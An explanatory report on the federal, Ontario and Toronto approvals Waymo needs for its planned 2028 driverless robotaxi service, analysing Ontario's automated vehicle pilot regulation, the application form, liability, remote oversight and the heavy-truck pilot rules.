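# Government approvals for Waymo's planned driverless robotaxis in Toronto

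## What has Waymo announced for Toronto, and which governments must agree?

Waymo, a California company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Casaletto (2026) reports in *Waymo eyes Toronto launch in 2028. Here's what to know* that Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles in more than 15 cities and provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week. On 16 October 2026, Waymo announced that Toronto would be its first Canadian market. People will first drive the cars to map the streets. The cars will then drive themselves with a trained person at the wheel. Waymo hopes to carry its first Toronto riders, without a driver, in 2028.

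Ontario has agreed to the early part of this plan, and Waymo has announced no approval beyond it. Casaletto reports that Waymo has approval for manual driving and testing under the province's automated vehicle pilot program. The pilot covers only testing, not a driverless taxi service, and participants must apply again before testing without a human in the driver's seat. EconoTimes pointed out in *Ontario Clears Waymo for Toronto Robotaxi Testing Ahead of 2028 Goal* (2026) that the regulation behind the program ends in October 2027, before the year Waymo wants to open.

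### The announcement of 16 October 2026

Waymo says on its blog that it is "laying the groundwork" for a fully autonomous service in Toronto, "with the goal of welcoming our first riders in 2028". "Fully autonomous" is the company's phrase for a car with no human driver. The 2028 date is Waymo's own target, and the company had not announced an opening date, fleet size or service area when EconoTimes reported on the plan the day after the post.

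The press release quoted in *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto* (McLauchlan, 2026) lists high-definition mapping of local streets first, then testing "with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel". During mapping, a person does all the driving while the car records its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo uses these recordings to build a detailed model of lanes, kerbs, signals and signs. The car later compares that model with what its sensors pick up, which helps it work out its position and detect changes.

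In the testing stage the software drives and the person watches, ready to take over. Casaletto reports that Waymo wants to use this work to adapt its system to Toronto's traffic patterns, road layout and weather. The mapping and testing stages may overlap. *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026), a Canadian Press report published by BNN Bloomberg, puts mapping and test runs with a driver in a single first phase, starting in the fall of 2026.

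The cars are all-electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, at least at first, according to Vorano (2026), in *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch*. The first riders may travel in a different vehicle, because Waymo is adding the newer Ojai to its American fleet and plans to bring the latest version of it to many more cities. A change of vehicle before 2028 would matter to the federal government, whose role concerns the car itself.

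Element Fleet Management, a Toronto company, will look after the fleet, and its work will include maintenance and customer service. In June, it announced a multi-year partnership with Waymo covering fleet management and operational services (Element Fleet Management, 2026). It extended the partnership to Canada on the day of the Toronto announcement (*Element expands strategic partnership with Waymo as autonomous mobility arrives in Canada*, 2026). The two companies speak of hundreds of jobs over time, some of them in "validation driving" (driving to check the system's performance). EconoTimes notes that they have not given a hiring timetable or total headcount, or said how they will divide the operating costs.

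Under the Government of Ontario's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, an applicant must own the vehicles it tests and must have either manufactured them or converted them into automated ones. Waymo is therefore the participant, and it is responsible to the province for a participant's duties even where Element cleans, charges and repairs the cars.

Press accounts disagree about the dates. Herger (2026) writes in *Waymo Comes to Toronto* that Waymo is preparing to launch its service in 2027. McGrath (2026) writes in *Waymo is coming to Toronto* that test drives will start "next year" (also 2027) and paid service in 2028. Waymo's own statement says the first riders will come in 2028, and Vorano quotes the company's website as promising that work will start with cars on Toronto streets "in the coming days". The company's version is the one to follow where the accounts conflict.

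Human drivers may leave Waymo's Toronto cars before 2028, the date given in the headline of McLauchlan's article. In American cities, Waymo has usually carried its own employees with an empty driver's seat before admitting the public. If it does the same in Toronto, it will need Ontario's permission for those employee rides before public service begins.

### On the street since October

The cars did arrive roughly when Waymo said they would. On 3 November 2026 MobileSyrup reported, in *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries*, that Torontonians had started to see them and were already raising safety concerns. (Reactions to the plan as a whole have been mixed: technology groups mostly welcomed it, while a group of tech workers and advocates asked governments to pause it.)

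It is safe to say that the first phase has begun, but it is less clear whether the cars have driven themselves in Toronto yet. The sightings do not settle the question, because a Waymo car on a mapping run looks much the same from the pavement as one on a supervised test. Both have somebody in the driver's seat, and a passer-by cannot tell whether that person or the software is steering.

Other automated vehicles were on Toronto's streets before Waymo's. The Canadian Press reports that Gatik, another California company, began rolling out 50 automated box trucks there for the grocer Loblaw in 2025. Ontario also has a separate pilot for certain trucks above 4,500 kilograms, the Government of Ontario's *Automated commercial motor vehicle pilot program*, which runs from August 2025 to August 2035. Its end date does not extend the time allowed for Waymo's passenger cars.

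### What Level 4 means, and what it leaves open

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that steer, brake, accelerate and watch the road in place of a human driver. Waymo calls its ADS the "Waymo Driver", which can be confusing when discussing whether a car has a driver.

The J3016 standard, from the engineering body SAE International, rates driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both at once, but the human must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upward the system does the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may prompt the human to take over, so someone must be ready. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, needs no human help within set conditions and must bring the car to a safe state by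 itself if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would do the same without being limited to set conditions.

That definition depends on the "set conditions", or operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a company has designed its ADS to drive. Engineers call them the operational design domain. A system can be Level 4 on dry streets in Phoenix without being designed for a Toronto side street after a snowfall, so a regulator cannot tell from the label alone whether the system can handle Toronto's conditions. Waymo writes on its Toronto page that it is "building" the sixth generation of its ADS to operate safely in diverse weather, which describes work still under way.

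The automation level also doesn't depend on who is in the car. During supervised testing, a safety driver, whom Waymo calls an "autonomous specialist", sits in the driver's seat, watches the ADS and can take control, but the system is still Level 4. When the safety driver gets out, the car becomes driverless, whether or not there are passengers in the back, and Waymo needs a different permission.

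Ontario's pilot counts a vehicle as automated from Level 3 up, but the law treats the levels differently. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, Ontario permits the use of Level 3 vehicles, although nobody yet sells them in Canada, and allows Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles on the road only for testing, under conditions. The current rules therefore don't allow a Level 4 taxi service open to the public, even if the tests go well.

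### Who decides what

Three governments have a say over different things. The federal government regulates the safety of the vehicle but does not decide whether it may drive on a particular Toronto street. The safety requirements are set under the federal Motor Vehicle Safety Act, for which Transport Canada is responsible. The Ontario government tells applicants that if an automated vehicle does not meet all of these requirements, they must get an exemption from Transport Canada before testing it in the province.

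Ontario decides whether a car may drive in traffic with nobody at the wheel, which is the most important question for Waymo's plan. The province regulates vehicles, drivers and road use through the Highway Traffic Act, and its Ministry of Transportation runs the pilot. McGrath describes the current Ontario government as broadly in favour of automated vehicles, which is encouraging for Waymo but has no legal force.

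The City of Toronto licenses taxis, limousines and app-based ride companies, and it manages the kerb where they stop. McGrath considers the matter "largely — but not entirely" out of the city's hands, and suggests that Toronto could cap the number of driverless cars downtown at busy times or use its licensing power to charge for them. McGrath also warns that the province might override such rules, as it has done with bike lanes and speed enforcement. The city has even less say over testing. A company that tests without a driver must inform the municipalities in which it will test and give them a plan for how its cars will deal with emergency crews and construction zones, but the pilot's published conditions do not require the municipalities to consent.

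The table sets Waymo's plan against these powers. Driverless testing has a row of its own because Ontario treats it as a separate step.

| Stage | Who drives | Which government must agree | Is consent known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | A person | Ontario, through the pilot | Yes |
| Supervised testing | The ADS, with a safety driver | Ontario, through the pilot; Ottawa too if the vehicle needs a federal exemption | Yes from Ontario; no federal exemption announced |
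| Driverless testing | The ADS, with the driver's seat empty | Ontario, on a new application; Ottawa too if the vehicle needs a federal exemption; Toronto receives notice | No |
| Paid driverless rides | The ADS, with the driver's seat empty | Ontario, under a rule that allows more than testing; Ottawa for the vehicle; Toronto for any licence its by-law requires | No |

The Canadian Press attributes the news of Ontario's approval to Waymo, so the public account of what the province approved comes largely from the company that received the approval. There is no particular reason to doubt that account, since the cars are on the street and the Ministry could easily correct a false claim. But the exact terms matter more than the fact of approval, because the Ministry approves a specific testing plan, and a participant must submit a new form to change it.

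The last two rows differ in whether Ontario can already give approval. It has allowed driverless testing under certain conditions since 2019, and Waymo can apply when it thinks it is ready. The pilot doesn't provide a way to approve paid driverless rides, so Ontario would have to make or change a rule before it could approve them.

Waymo appears to read the law similarly. Vigliotti (2025) reported in *Could driverless vehicles soon land on Ontario's roads?* that the company's consultants registered in the summer of 2025 to lobby the province about a future regulatory framework. A registration with the City of Toronto followed on 6 November 2025, according to blogTO's *Waymo self-driving taxis could be coming to Toronto* (2025). Before the Toronto plan was public, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher said the company was advocating across Canada for "legal frameworks that would allow us" to bring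 the driverless service there, in a statement carried by Seek Your Sounds in *Waymo looks to bring self driving taxis to Canada*.

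## What does Ontario's pilot regulation allow Waymo to do now?

The Government of Ontario's pilot regulation, *Ontario Regulation 306/15* (2015), allows Waymo to drive automated cars on Ontario's roads only to test them. The word "passengers" appears in it once, in a rule about insurance, and the word "fare" does not appear, which leaves some room for argument about what a test may include.

### A ban with one exception

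Section 4 bans anyone from driving an automated vehicle on a highway, or permitting its operation there, except as the regulation allows. In Ontario law, "highway" includes ordinary city streets. Section 5 makes the exception Waymo relies on. The Registrar must have approved the vehicle's owner, and anyone driving the vehicle must do so "only for testing purposes" under the pilot.

Every trip must meet both conditions, so approval is not a general licence to run automated cars. If an approved company sent an automated car to pick up an executive from the airport without testing anything, the trip would fall under the ban.

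The ban applies even when the ADS is switched off, so a car fitted with a Level 4 system needs approval even while a person is driving it. This is why Waymo needed the province's permission for mapping. A mapping car with cameras on the roof but no ADS would not be an automated vehicle and would not need approval under the pilot.

Casaletto reports that Waymo's approval covers manual driving, so the Ministry seems to read "testing purposes" broadly enough to include mapping, which in everyday terms is preparation for testing.

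### Which cars may Waymo test?

Only a vehicle's owner may apply for approval, and section 7 sets different requirements for the owner depending on how the vehicle became automated.

If an ordinary vehicle was converted into an automated one, the applicant must own the vehicle and have done the conversion. It must also be a manufacturer of automated vehicles, a technology company, an academic or research institution, or a maker of parts for automated driving systems, and it must satisfy the Registrar that it has the expertise to do the conversion properly. If the vehicle was built as an automated one, the applicant must be its original manufacturer and its owner. Under the federal Motor Vehicle Safety Act, the manufacturer must also be either authorized to apply the national safety mark (a label certifying that a vehicle meets Canadian standards) or registered as a foreign manufacturer.

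The Jaguar I-Pace is straightforward to classify because Jaguar built it as an ordinary electric SUV for human drivers, and Waymo adds the sensors, computers and software. It is fairly safe to infer from the regulation's wording that Waymo is therefore the converter and must own the cars it tests. Ontario has admitted Waymo to the pilot, which it could properly do only if the Registrar accepted that Waymo met section 7.

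The Ojai is harder to classify. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds the vehicle for Waymo, and Waymo wrote on 6 October 2026 that a new version was "ramping up production at our Mesa, AZ driver integration plant". The Ojai could be a conversion or a vehicle automated from the start, and the regulation defines neither expression. However, it defines an automated vehicle as one "with an automated driving system", which favours conversion. If the Ojai leaves Zeekr's factory without such a system, it becomes an automated vehicle only when Waymo installs one in Arizona. Waymo could then test it on the same terms as the Jaguar.

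The Arizona plant could also be seen as finishing the manufacture of a vehicle that was always going to be automated, since the Ojai is a custom vehicle designed to be a robotaxi and Waymo calls the work in Mesa "production". Under this reading, Waymo would have to show that it is the original manufacturer and that it has the federal standing section 7 requires. If the Registrar decided that Zeekr was the original manufacturer, Waymo could not test the Ojai in Ontario, because only Zeekr could apply, and only for cars that Zeekr owned. The conversion reading fits the definitions better, but all of this is inference, and the decision is up to the Registrar.

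If the Ojai qualifies, switching to it would take little paperwork. Under section 14, an approved owner that starts testing a make or model missing from its original application must notify the Registrar within 10 days of the change, but doesn't have to wait for permission. However, the Registrar can require more through the conditions of an approval, and a company that is wrong about section 7 could lose its approval, so Waymo has good reason to ask first.

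Element Fleet Management announced in June that its partnership with Waymo would draw on Element's "capital strength", while Waymo would remain responsible for validating the ADS. Fleet companies often buy vehicles and lease them to the business that uses them. If Element did this in Toronto, it would own cars that Waymo had converted. On a plain reading of section 7, neither company could then apply, because neither would both own the cars and have converted them.

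Waymo might count as an owner without holding title to the cars. The regulation extends "owner" to include the "operator" as defined in section 16(1) of the Highway Traffic Act, which is roughly the person responsible for running a commercial vehicle. Waymo would qualify only if that definition covers a robotaxi, but section 16 mainly concerns truck and bus companies and probably doesn't cover a five-seat SUV. The June announcement does not mention a lease. The simplest arrangement under the pilot is for Waymo to own the cars and pay Element to look after them.

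### The Registrar's powers

An application must include any information the Registrar requests about the applicant, vehicles, testing or drivers. The Registrar may also ask the applicant to demonstrate that a vehicle meets the ordinary legal requirements and "is capable of being driven safely in Ontario". The regulation sets no standard for that demonstration, such as a minimum mileage, pass mark or winter trial, so how demanding it is depends largely on the Registrar.

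Under section 9, the Registrar may approve an application, with or without conditions, or refuse it if not satisfied that the testing will be safe and lawful. The regulation itself does not limit the number of cars or where, when and in what weather they may drive. Any such limits on Waymo's test cars come from the conditions of its approval or from its own testing plan.

The Registrar can also end the testing quickly. Under section 10, the Registrar may revoke an approval if the company gave false or materially incomplete information, broke a condition, stopped meeting section 7's requirements, or tested in a way that breached the regulation. The Registrar may also revoke it if he or she believes that future testing will not be safe and lawful. Approval ends on the day the company receives notice of the revocation, and the regulation treats an email as received on the next business day.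 The regulation provides no appeal, although a company could ask a court to review the decision.

This is a reasonable way to supervise an experiment, but it would be risky for a taxi business, because its leases, employees and customers would depend on an approval that could end suddenly.

### What Waymo must do while it tests

Section 13 requires the safety driver to stay in the driver's seat at all times, monitor the vehicle, carry a copy of the approval, and show it to a police officer on demand. After a collision or at a traffic stop, the safety driver must also tell the officer that the vehicle is automated and being tested.

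The car must also give the safety driver an easily accessible way to switch the ADS on and off, and a way to take over all the driving. If the ADS detects a failure, it must safely alert the safety driver. It must then require the driver to take over or, if the driver does not or cannot, move the car out of traffic and stop.

A person in the driver's seat is legally the driver whether or not the automated driving system is on, and the Highway Traffic Act applies to that person with any necessary modifications. If the software ran a red light during a supervised test, the police could treat the Waymo employee in the seat as the driver. This gives the employee a strong reason to intervene in time, though it may seem harsh on someone who was only watching.

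Waymo must insure each car for at least $5 million against liability for injury, death and property damage. The minimum is $8 million for vehicles that seat eight or more passengers, but this higher minimum does not apply to the Jaguar.

Waymo must report any collision, however minor, to the Registrar within 10 days. The report must identify the vehicles and people involved and give the location, the apparent cause, and the details of any injury or damage. The Registrar can ask for other relevant information. Waymo must also keep its records until three years after the regulation ends, which is October 2030 under the current end date.

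According to the Government of Ontario's page about the pilot, the Ministry will also meet participants twice a year, and participants must file an annual report. The report covers topics including testing speeds, types of road, collisions and disengagements (occasions when the ADS stops driving or a person takes over). The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish this information, so Torontonians will depend on what Waymo or the Ministry chooses to release about the tests.

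The regulation required the Minister to complete an evaluation of the pilot before 1 January 2026, and Ontario left that deadline unchanged when it set the current end date. Waymo's Toronto tests began too late to contribute to the evaluation, but the Minister can still ask Waymo for a written report at any time.

### How the 2019 amendment allowed an empty driver's seat

When the pilot began in January 2016, every test car needed a driver. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 517/18* (2018) changed this from 1 January 2019 by adding section 13.1, under which the driver's duties do not apply to a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle "when it is being operated without a driver".

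The amendment allows driverless testing by removing the obstacles to it, though no sentence in the regulation declares such testing lawful. It removed the duty to remain in the driver's seat and limited the equipment rules on alerts and takeover controls to vehicles that will have a driver. It also lifted the rule in Ontario's stunt-driving regulation that makes it a stunt to drive with nobody in the driver's seat.

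A driverless test must still be a test, and Waymo would need a fresh approval for it under section 9.

The amendment also addressed who pays after a crash. In an ordinary claim, an injured person generally has to prove that somebody drove negligently, which is hard when nobody was in the driver's seat. Section 2.1 allows the injured person to recover from the owner or lessee for loss caused by "the use or operation" of a vehicle operating without a driver, reduced for any fault of their own. The section does not mention negligence, so the injured person appears not to have to prove it. A court might read the section more narrowly, but its evident purpose is to make sure there is somebody to sue. Because it covers lessees as well as owners, Waymo could not avoid such claims by leasing its cars from Element.

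In 2021, only two of the pilot's fourteen participants had approval for driverless testing, according to the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Proposed Amendments to Ontario Regulation 306/15*, a summary for a public consultation that year. *A future of driverless rides draws closer* (Forster, 2026) reports that Ontario had approved 15 organizations "to test driverless vehicles" as of June 2025. That number probably covers everyone in the pilot, including companies that test with a safety driver, because otherwise nearly every participant would have moved to driverless testing in four years.

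### Can a paid ride be a test?

Waymo's business is selling rides, so it matters whether "only for testing purposes" would let the company carry paying members of the public and describe each trip as a test.

The argument that Waymo could carry paying passengers as part of testing is stronger than it first appears, because the regulation does not define testing or prohibit passengers or fares. Besides driving, a robotaxi company has to test whether its cars can find a customer at a crowded kerb, wait while somebody loads a pushchair, and cope when the last passenger leaves a door open. Employees can act out these situations, but they may not behave as paying customers do.

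The Ontario Ministry of Transportation has accepted that charging money can help with testing. It wrote in its 2021 summary that letting participants carry goods and charge a fee would enable them to "fully test their vehicles' capabilities, service delivery models" and the demand for short connecting trips. Some commercial work already takes place under the pilot. BNN Bloomberg places Gatik's trucks for Loblaw in the same provincial program, and the use of 50 trucks suggests that they serve Loblaw's business as well as Gatik's research.

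The difficulty is the word "only". When a customer buys a ride to Union Station, Waymo earns money by taking them there. Waymo may also learn something from the trip, but then testing is one purpose among several. If collecting useful data were enough to make a trip a test, a company could run a permanent taxi service under the pilot, and the limit in section 5 would mean nothing. Gatik's grocery deliveries suggest that the Ministry tolerates some commercial use, but they do not settle what the regulation means for passengers.

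The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's description of the pilot also suggests that it is not meant for a public taxi service. Its consultation notice, *Automated Vehicles Pilot Project* (2021), describes the pilot as a time to evaluate automated vehicles before they become "widely available to the public". A taxi that anyone can order through an app is widely available in this sense. Seek Your Sounds reported that Waymo has called for new legal frameworks, which suggests that the company agrees.

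The Registrar could not authorize a paid public service by adding a condition to Waymo's approval, because section 9 only gives the Registrar power to approve testing and attach conditions to it. The better reading is therefore that Waymo cannot run a paid service open to the public under this regulation, with or without a safety driver.

### The proposal to allow fees

Ontario once considered changing its licence plate rules to allow pilot participants to charge. An automated vehicle needs a plate or a special permit to go on the road, and one option is a manufacturer plate, or M-Plate. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation introduced these on 1 January 2016 for makers of vehicles and components, who may use them for "testing, demonstration, evaluation and exhibition", according to its *Manufacturer Licence Plate*. They are particularly useful for unusual vehicles, such as driverless shuttles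 that do not meet the federal safety standards, because many of these cannot get any other plate.

The 2021 proposal would have made M-Plates available to all pilot participants and let them use M-Plate vehicles to carry goods and charge a fee. It would also have opened the pilot to municipalities, transit companies and others, and allowed any participant to modify and test vehicles that were automated from the start. That last change would have removed the doubt about the Ojai.

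The Ontario Ministry of Transportation decided on 8 August 2025 not to proceed with any of these proposals. It had consulted on them from 29 September to 13 November 2021, and in July 2023 it announced that it was still reviewing the file. The consultation drew eight comments, which the Ministry described as "generally positive, with some reservations". The favourable comments supported a larger pilot and wider use of M-Plates. The critical ones were mostly about insurance, liability and the small delivery robots included in the same package. The Ministry attributed its decision to the comments and to "ongoing stakeholder engagement", but did not explain which factors were decisive.

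The Ministry dropped the fee as part of a bundle of proposals that also included automated farm vehicles, and it gave no separate reason for doing so, so the decision doesn't show that it rejected robotaxi fares. It is also unclear whether the fee would have covered passengers, because the summary refers to carrying "freight/goods" but mentions shuttles elsewhere. The Ministry did think that participants with M-Plates needed a rule change before they could charge, and it never made that change.

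This restriction may not affect the Jaguars, because a car that meets federal standards can presumably take ordinary plates. Waymo would then face the permit rules in the Government of Ontario's *R.R.O. 1990, Regulation 628* (1990), which require a special class of permit, the U10, for many vehicles that carry passengers as a service. The applicant must declare, among other things, that the vehicle has the right insurance and a current semi-annual inspection sticker. A robotaxi might fall within an exception. But even with the right permit and plates, Waymo would still have to comply with section 5 of the pilot regulation, and changing the plates would not make a taxi ride count as a test.

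According to Forster, a company in California needs one permit to test driverless vehicles, another permit and a passenger safety plan to carry people during those tests, and a deployment permit to charge fares. Ontario has a single kind of approval, so the Registrar has to decide case by case what to allow in a test with passengers.

It is less clear whether the regulation allows unpaid rides. Rides by Waymo employees who report on the car's behaviour clearly count as "testing purposes". Unpaid rides by invited members of the public who give feedback would probably count too, if the Registrar agreed, but this would be harder to argue as more of them used the cars simply to get to work. The present regulation ends in October 2027, so Waymo could not rely on it to carry its first riders in 2028, even if they paid nothing.

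## What must Waymo show Ontario before it removes the human driver?

To test with an empty driver's seat, Waymo must apply to the Ministry again and declare that its technology is safe. It must also explain how somebody could stop the car, give the police and the city a plan for emergencies and roadworks, and find an insurer willing to cover crashes regardless of fault. It does not have to drive a set distance in Toronto with a safety driver first, or show a crash rate below a set figure. The standard application requires fairly little, so the difficulty depends mostly on how much more the Registrar demands.

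### The application form

Waymo would apply using form 5084E, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Form* (2023). Every participant completes Part A, and those who want to test Level 4 or 5 vehicles without a driver also complete Part B. The ministry's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Guide* (2023) requires a company already in the pilot to fill in the whole form again. If the Registrar approves driverless testing, the company must carry the new approval in its cars and destroy the old one.

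Part A covers matters Waymo should already have dealt with to join the pilot. The company confirms that it owns the cars, lists them by make, model, year and identification number, and explains how it has protected them against cyberattack. It can choose the format of the cybersecurity explanation, which makes applications harder to compare.

Part B starts with a declaration that the technology is "safe and effective based on satisfactory results from prior testing". The form gives a closed course as an example. It does not require testing on public roads, in Ontario or with a safety driver, and it sets no minimum distance. On a literal reading, Waymo could apply now and rely on its American experience, which it puts at more than 450 million kilometres without a human driver. The Registrar could still reasonably refuse if they had seen no supervised driving in Toronto.

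The Ministry may also request "tangible evidence" that the car can handle traffic effectively and lawfully, such as a video or an in-person demonstration. A video would be weak evidence if Waymo could choose the day and the route. A demonstration on streets chosen by the Ministry would be more informative, but the form does not require one.

Waymo must also declare its operating conditions, but the form has no separate questions about snow, ice or visibility. An earlier programme page, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Ontario's Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, warned that "certain conditions may prevent driverless testing in bad weather". The form and the newer programme page omit this warning. Any weather limit on Waymo would therefore come from its own declaration or from a condition set by the Registrar.

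The guide advises applicants to allow 5 to 10 business days for a review. That is enough time to check that an application is complete and watch a demonstration, but it is very short for an independent examination of a Level 4 system. The Registrar can take longer. A false statement on the form can lead to suspension from the pilot, a fine or imprisonment.

### The plan for police, firefighters and roadworks

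Before driverless testing starts, Waymo must give a written "work zone and law enforcement interaction plan" to the Ministry, the City Clerk, the police and first responders. The plan must explain how the car will behave around police and emergency vehicles, react to construction zones, and interact with the people working there.

The form doesn't list the situations the plan must cover, but a useful plan would tell firefighters how to keep the car from moving and whom to call if it blocks a hydrant. It would also tell police officers directing traffic by hand whether the car will obey a wave that contradicts a green light. Construction zones deserve particular attention because, as McLauchlan reports, Waymo has recalled thousands of vehicles after some of its cars drove into such zones by mistake.

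Waymo must also tell the city in writing where it will test. It needs separate approval from the Ministry to test on a provincial highway, such as Highway 401. Each car must carry a "Self-driving vehicle" sign on the passenger side of the windshield and another clearly visible from behind.

The recipients of the plan cannot formally reject it. If Toronto's fire service thought the instructions for disabling a car were useless, it could complain to the Registrar, who could make a better plan a condition of approval.

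### Who accepts the cost of a crash?

Part B requires the applicant or operator to accept "full liability". A senior executive of its insurer must also sign an undertaking that the policy will cover liability for injury, death or property damage, whether or not the operator or the technology is at fault.

The wording is awkward, because a liability insurer normally pays only when its customer is legally responsible. It probably means that the insurer can't refuse an injured pedestrian's claim by arguing that nobody at Waymo was careless and the software worked as designed. This would fit the pilot regulation, which lets an injured person recover damages from the owner of a driverless car. Under the narrower wording of the earlier programme page, participants accepted liability for at-fault collisions caused by the technology.

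Ontario's pilot requires Waymo to assume full liability for its vehicles, as McGrath writes, but only for driverless testing. The form places the requirement in Part B, so it does not apply to Waymo's current tests with people at the wheel.

Getting an insurer to sign may be one of the harder parts of the application. Waymo can make most of the other declarations itself, but an insurer would be risking its own money, so it has good reason to examine Waymo's claims history first.

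### What is the federal Safety Assessment for?

The guide refers applicants to two pages of Transport Canada's *Safety assessment for automated driving systems in Canada* (2018) for help with cybersecurity. This federal document is a voluntary tool for developers who plan to make, import, operate or sell automated vehicles in Canada. It addresses safety issues that regulations did not cover at the time, and Transport Canada aligned it closely with guidance from other countries, including the United States.

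Ontario's guide recommends the document only as something applicants "may find helpful". Waymo doesn't have to send the Ministry a completed assessment, and completing one wouldn't entitle it to approval.

A company could use such a review for much more than cybersecurity, because rules written for ordinary cars leave out most of what a driver does. The table lists the main issues a thorough review of a driverless taxi would need to address and the kind of evidence that would be convincing for each.

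| Matter | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | A precise list of roads, speeds and weather, with test logs showing that the car stops or stays parked outside them |
| Detecting and responding to hazards | Results from staged tests and real streets, including the cases the system missed |
| Equipment failure | Tests in which engineers disable a sensor, computer or brake circuit and record whether the car stops safely |
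| Cybersecurity | Reports from outside testers who tried to break in, and a record of how quickly the company fixed what they found |
| Passengers and first responders | Trials with people who have never used the car, including getting out in an emergency |
| Software updates | Repeated tests before each update reaches the street |

Waymo prepares its own safety case for driverless operation, so it should already have much of this evidence. The Registrar can request that evidence under section 8 of the pilot regulation, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 306/15*, but the standard form does not require it.

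### How safe is safe enough?

Neither the pilot regulation nor form 5084E contains a numerical safety threshold, so the Registrar has to judge what is safe enough.

In June 2025, the tenth year of the pilot, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation asked a meeting of Canadian transport administrators to consider whether automated vehicles should be as safe as human drivers, significantly safer or nearly perfect. The question came at the end of the Ministry's slides, *Automated Vehicles (AVs) in Ontario* (2025).

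There are reasonable arguments for not setting a target crash rate. A single rate could hide important differences, such as excellent driving on wide roads but poor driving around cyclists. A company could also improve its rate by choosing easy streets. But without a target, Waymo cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and the public cannot check whether the Registrar applied the same standard to two companies. Publishing a list of the evidence the Registrar expects would help with both problems, even without a target.

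### Who can stop the car?

The Ministry has changed its wording on human oversight. In 2021, its programme page required "full human oversight of the vehicle's functionality" whenever a driverless vehicle was on a public road. The overseer could ride as a passenger or monitor the vehicle from elsewhere, but had to be able to intervene and bring it to a safe stop.

The 2023 form requires a "direct oversight function capable of bringing the vehicle to a safe stop", such as a trained passenger with a stop switch or a remote control and communication link. The Government of Ontario's newer programme page requires the applicant to be able to "monitor and control the vehicle if required" and bring it to a safe stop if necessary, and to explain how it will do so.

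The newer wording puts the duty on the company and no longer states that a person must oversee the vehicle at all times. A person still seems to be expected, since a "remote operator" must keep a copy of the approval. It is unclear whether that person must watch each car continuously, but the phrase "if required" suggests that stepping in when needed may be enough.

When Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) encounters a situation it cannot resolve, such as a lane blocked by a delivery van, it can request remote assistance. A person elsewhere views what the car's sensors show and answers a question or suggests a path. The ADS continues to steer and brake, and it determines how to follow the suggestion safely.

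Remote assistance of this kind does not automatically meet Ontario's requirement. It works well when the software detects a problem and sends a request for help. But if a car drives into a closed lane and the software does not detect the mistake, it sends no request. To stop the car, someone must notice the mistake independently and be able to send a stop command. Waymo would need to show the Ministry that its remote staff, or another part of its operation, can do this.

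Waymo would also have to explain what happens if the mobile connection fails and a remote stop command can't reach the car. A Level 4 system should then stop safely by itself, and the Ministry could ask Waymo to demonstrate this by cutting the connection during a test.

Ontario sets no limit on how many cars one remote worker may serve. Waymo's business depends on sharing each worker among many cars, because it would save little labour if each car needed its own full-time worker. Sharing is reasonable if requests for help are rare and spread out, but it would work less well if a power failure darkened traffic signals across downtown and dozens of cars needed help at once. How long a car waits for an answer on the worst day of the year is therefore more informative than the average number of cars per worker, and the Registrar could ask for both figures.

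The pilot regulation gives no duties to an overseer. The requirement comes from the Ministry's form, and the Registrar can make it binding as a condition of approval. The Ministry can therefore tighten or relax oversight without amending the regulation. For example, it could require an employee in the passenger seat for the first few months of Waymo's driverless tests.

### The stricter rules for heavy trucks

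Ontario has written much more detailed conditions for the heavy-truck pilot that began in August 2025. They do not apply to Waymo's cars, but they are good evidence of what the Ministry considers sensible when it writes rules from scratch.

The Ontario Ministry of Transportation requires each truck company to agree on a graduated testing plan before testing starts. The company begins with a driver aboard on lower-risk roads, perhaps avoiding school zones, darkness and bad weather. It must show that the truck operates safely there before moving to more difficult conditions, and it then goes through similar stages again without a driver.

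| Subject | Passenger-car pilot | Heavy-truck pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before the driver leaves | Satisfactory prior testing, with no minimum | At least 100,000 km in North America and two years in Ontario with a driver |
| Location of a remote overseer | No rule | Ontario |
| Overseer's qualifications | A trained person, if aboard | A commercial driver's qualifications and at least three years' experience |
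| Snow-covered roads or poor visibility | No specific rule | A driver must take control unless the Ministry has approved testing in those conditions |
| Role of municipalities | Receive notice and the interaction plan | Give feedback and may recommend restrictions |
| After a collision in automated mode | Report to the Ministry within 10 days | Report within 24 hours and keep the truck off the road until the Ministry allows it back |
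| Minimum liability insurance | $5 million for a car like Waymo's | $10 million |

The two-year rule would be the most inconvenient for Waymo. If it applied to cars, and Waymo had started supervised tests when it announced its plans in October 2026, the company could not remove its safety drivers before October 2028. That would leave less than three months to test without them and open to the public in 2028, its target year. The truck conditions are somewhat inconsistent about this requirement, because a guidance table describes the same distance and period as something the Ministry "could consider".

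The distance requirement is much less demanding. Even a perfect record over 100,000 kilometres proves little about serious crashes. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in that distance (at the 95% confidence level), or about one every 33,000 kilometres. At that rate, a motorist driving 15,000 kilometres a year would have a serious crash about every two years. The time requirement is more useful because two years in Ontario include two winters and many kinds of roadworks.

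The truck pilot's rules on remote work are closer to Waymo's methods. The remote overseer, whom the Ministry calls an "assistant", may start a safe stop, move the truck out of other people's way, or advise it to change lanes around construction, but may not control it remotely for regular driving. So the Ministry already accepts, for vehicles much heavier than a Jaguar, that a remote person can advise an ADS without driving. If the Registrar copied the pilot's location rule, Waymo's main difficulty would be that it could not use staff outside the province to oversee its Toronto cars.

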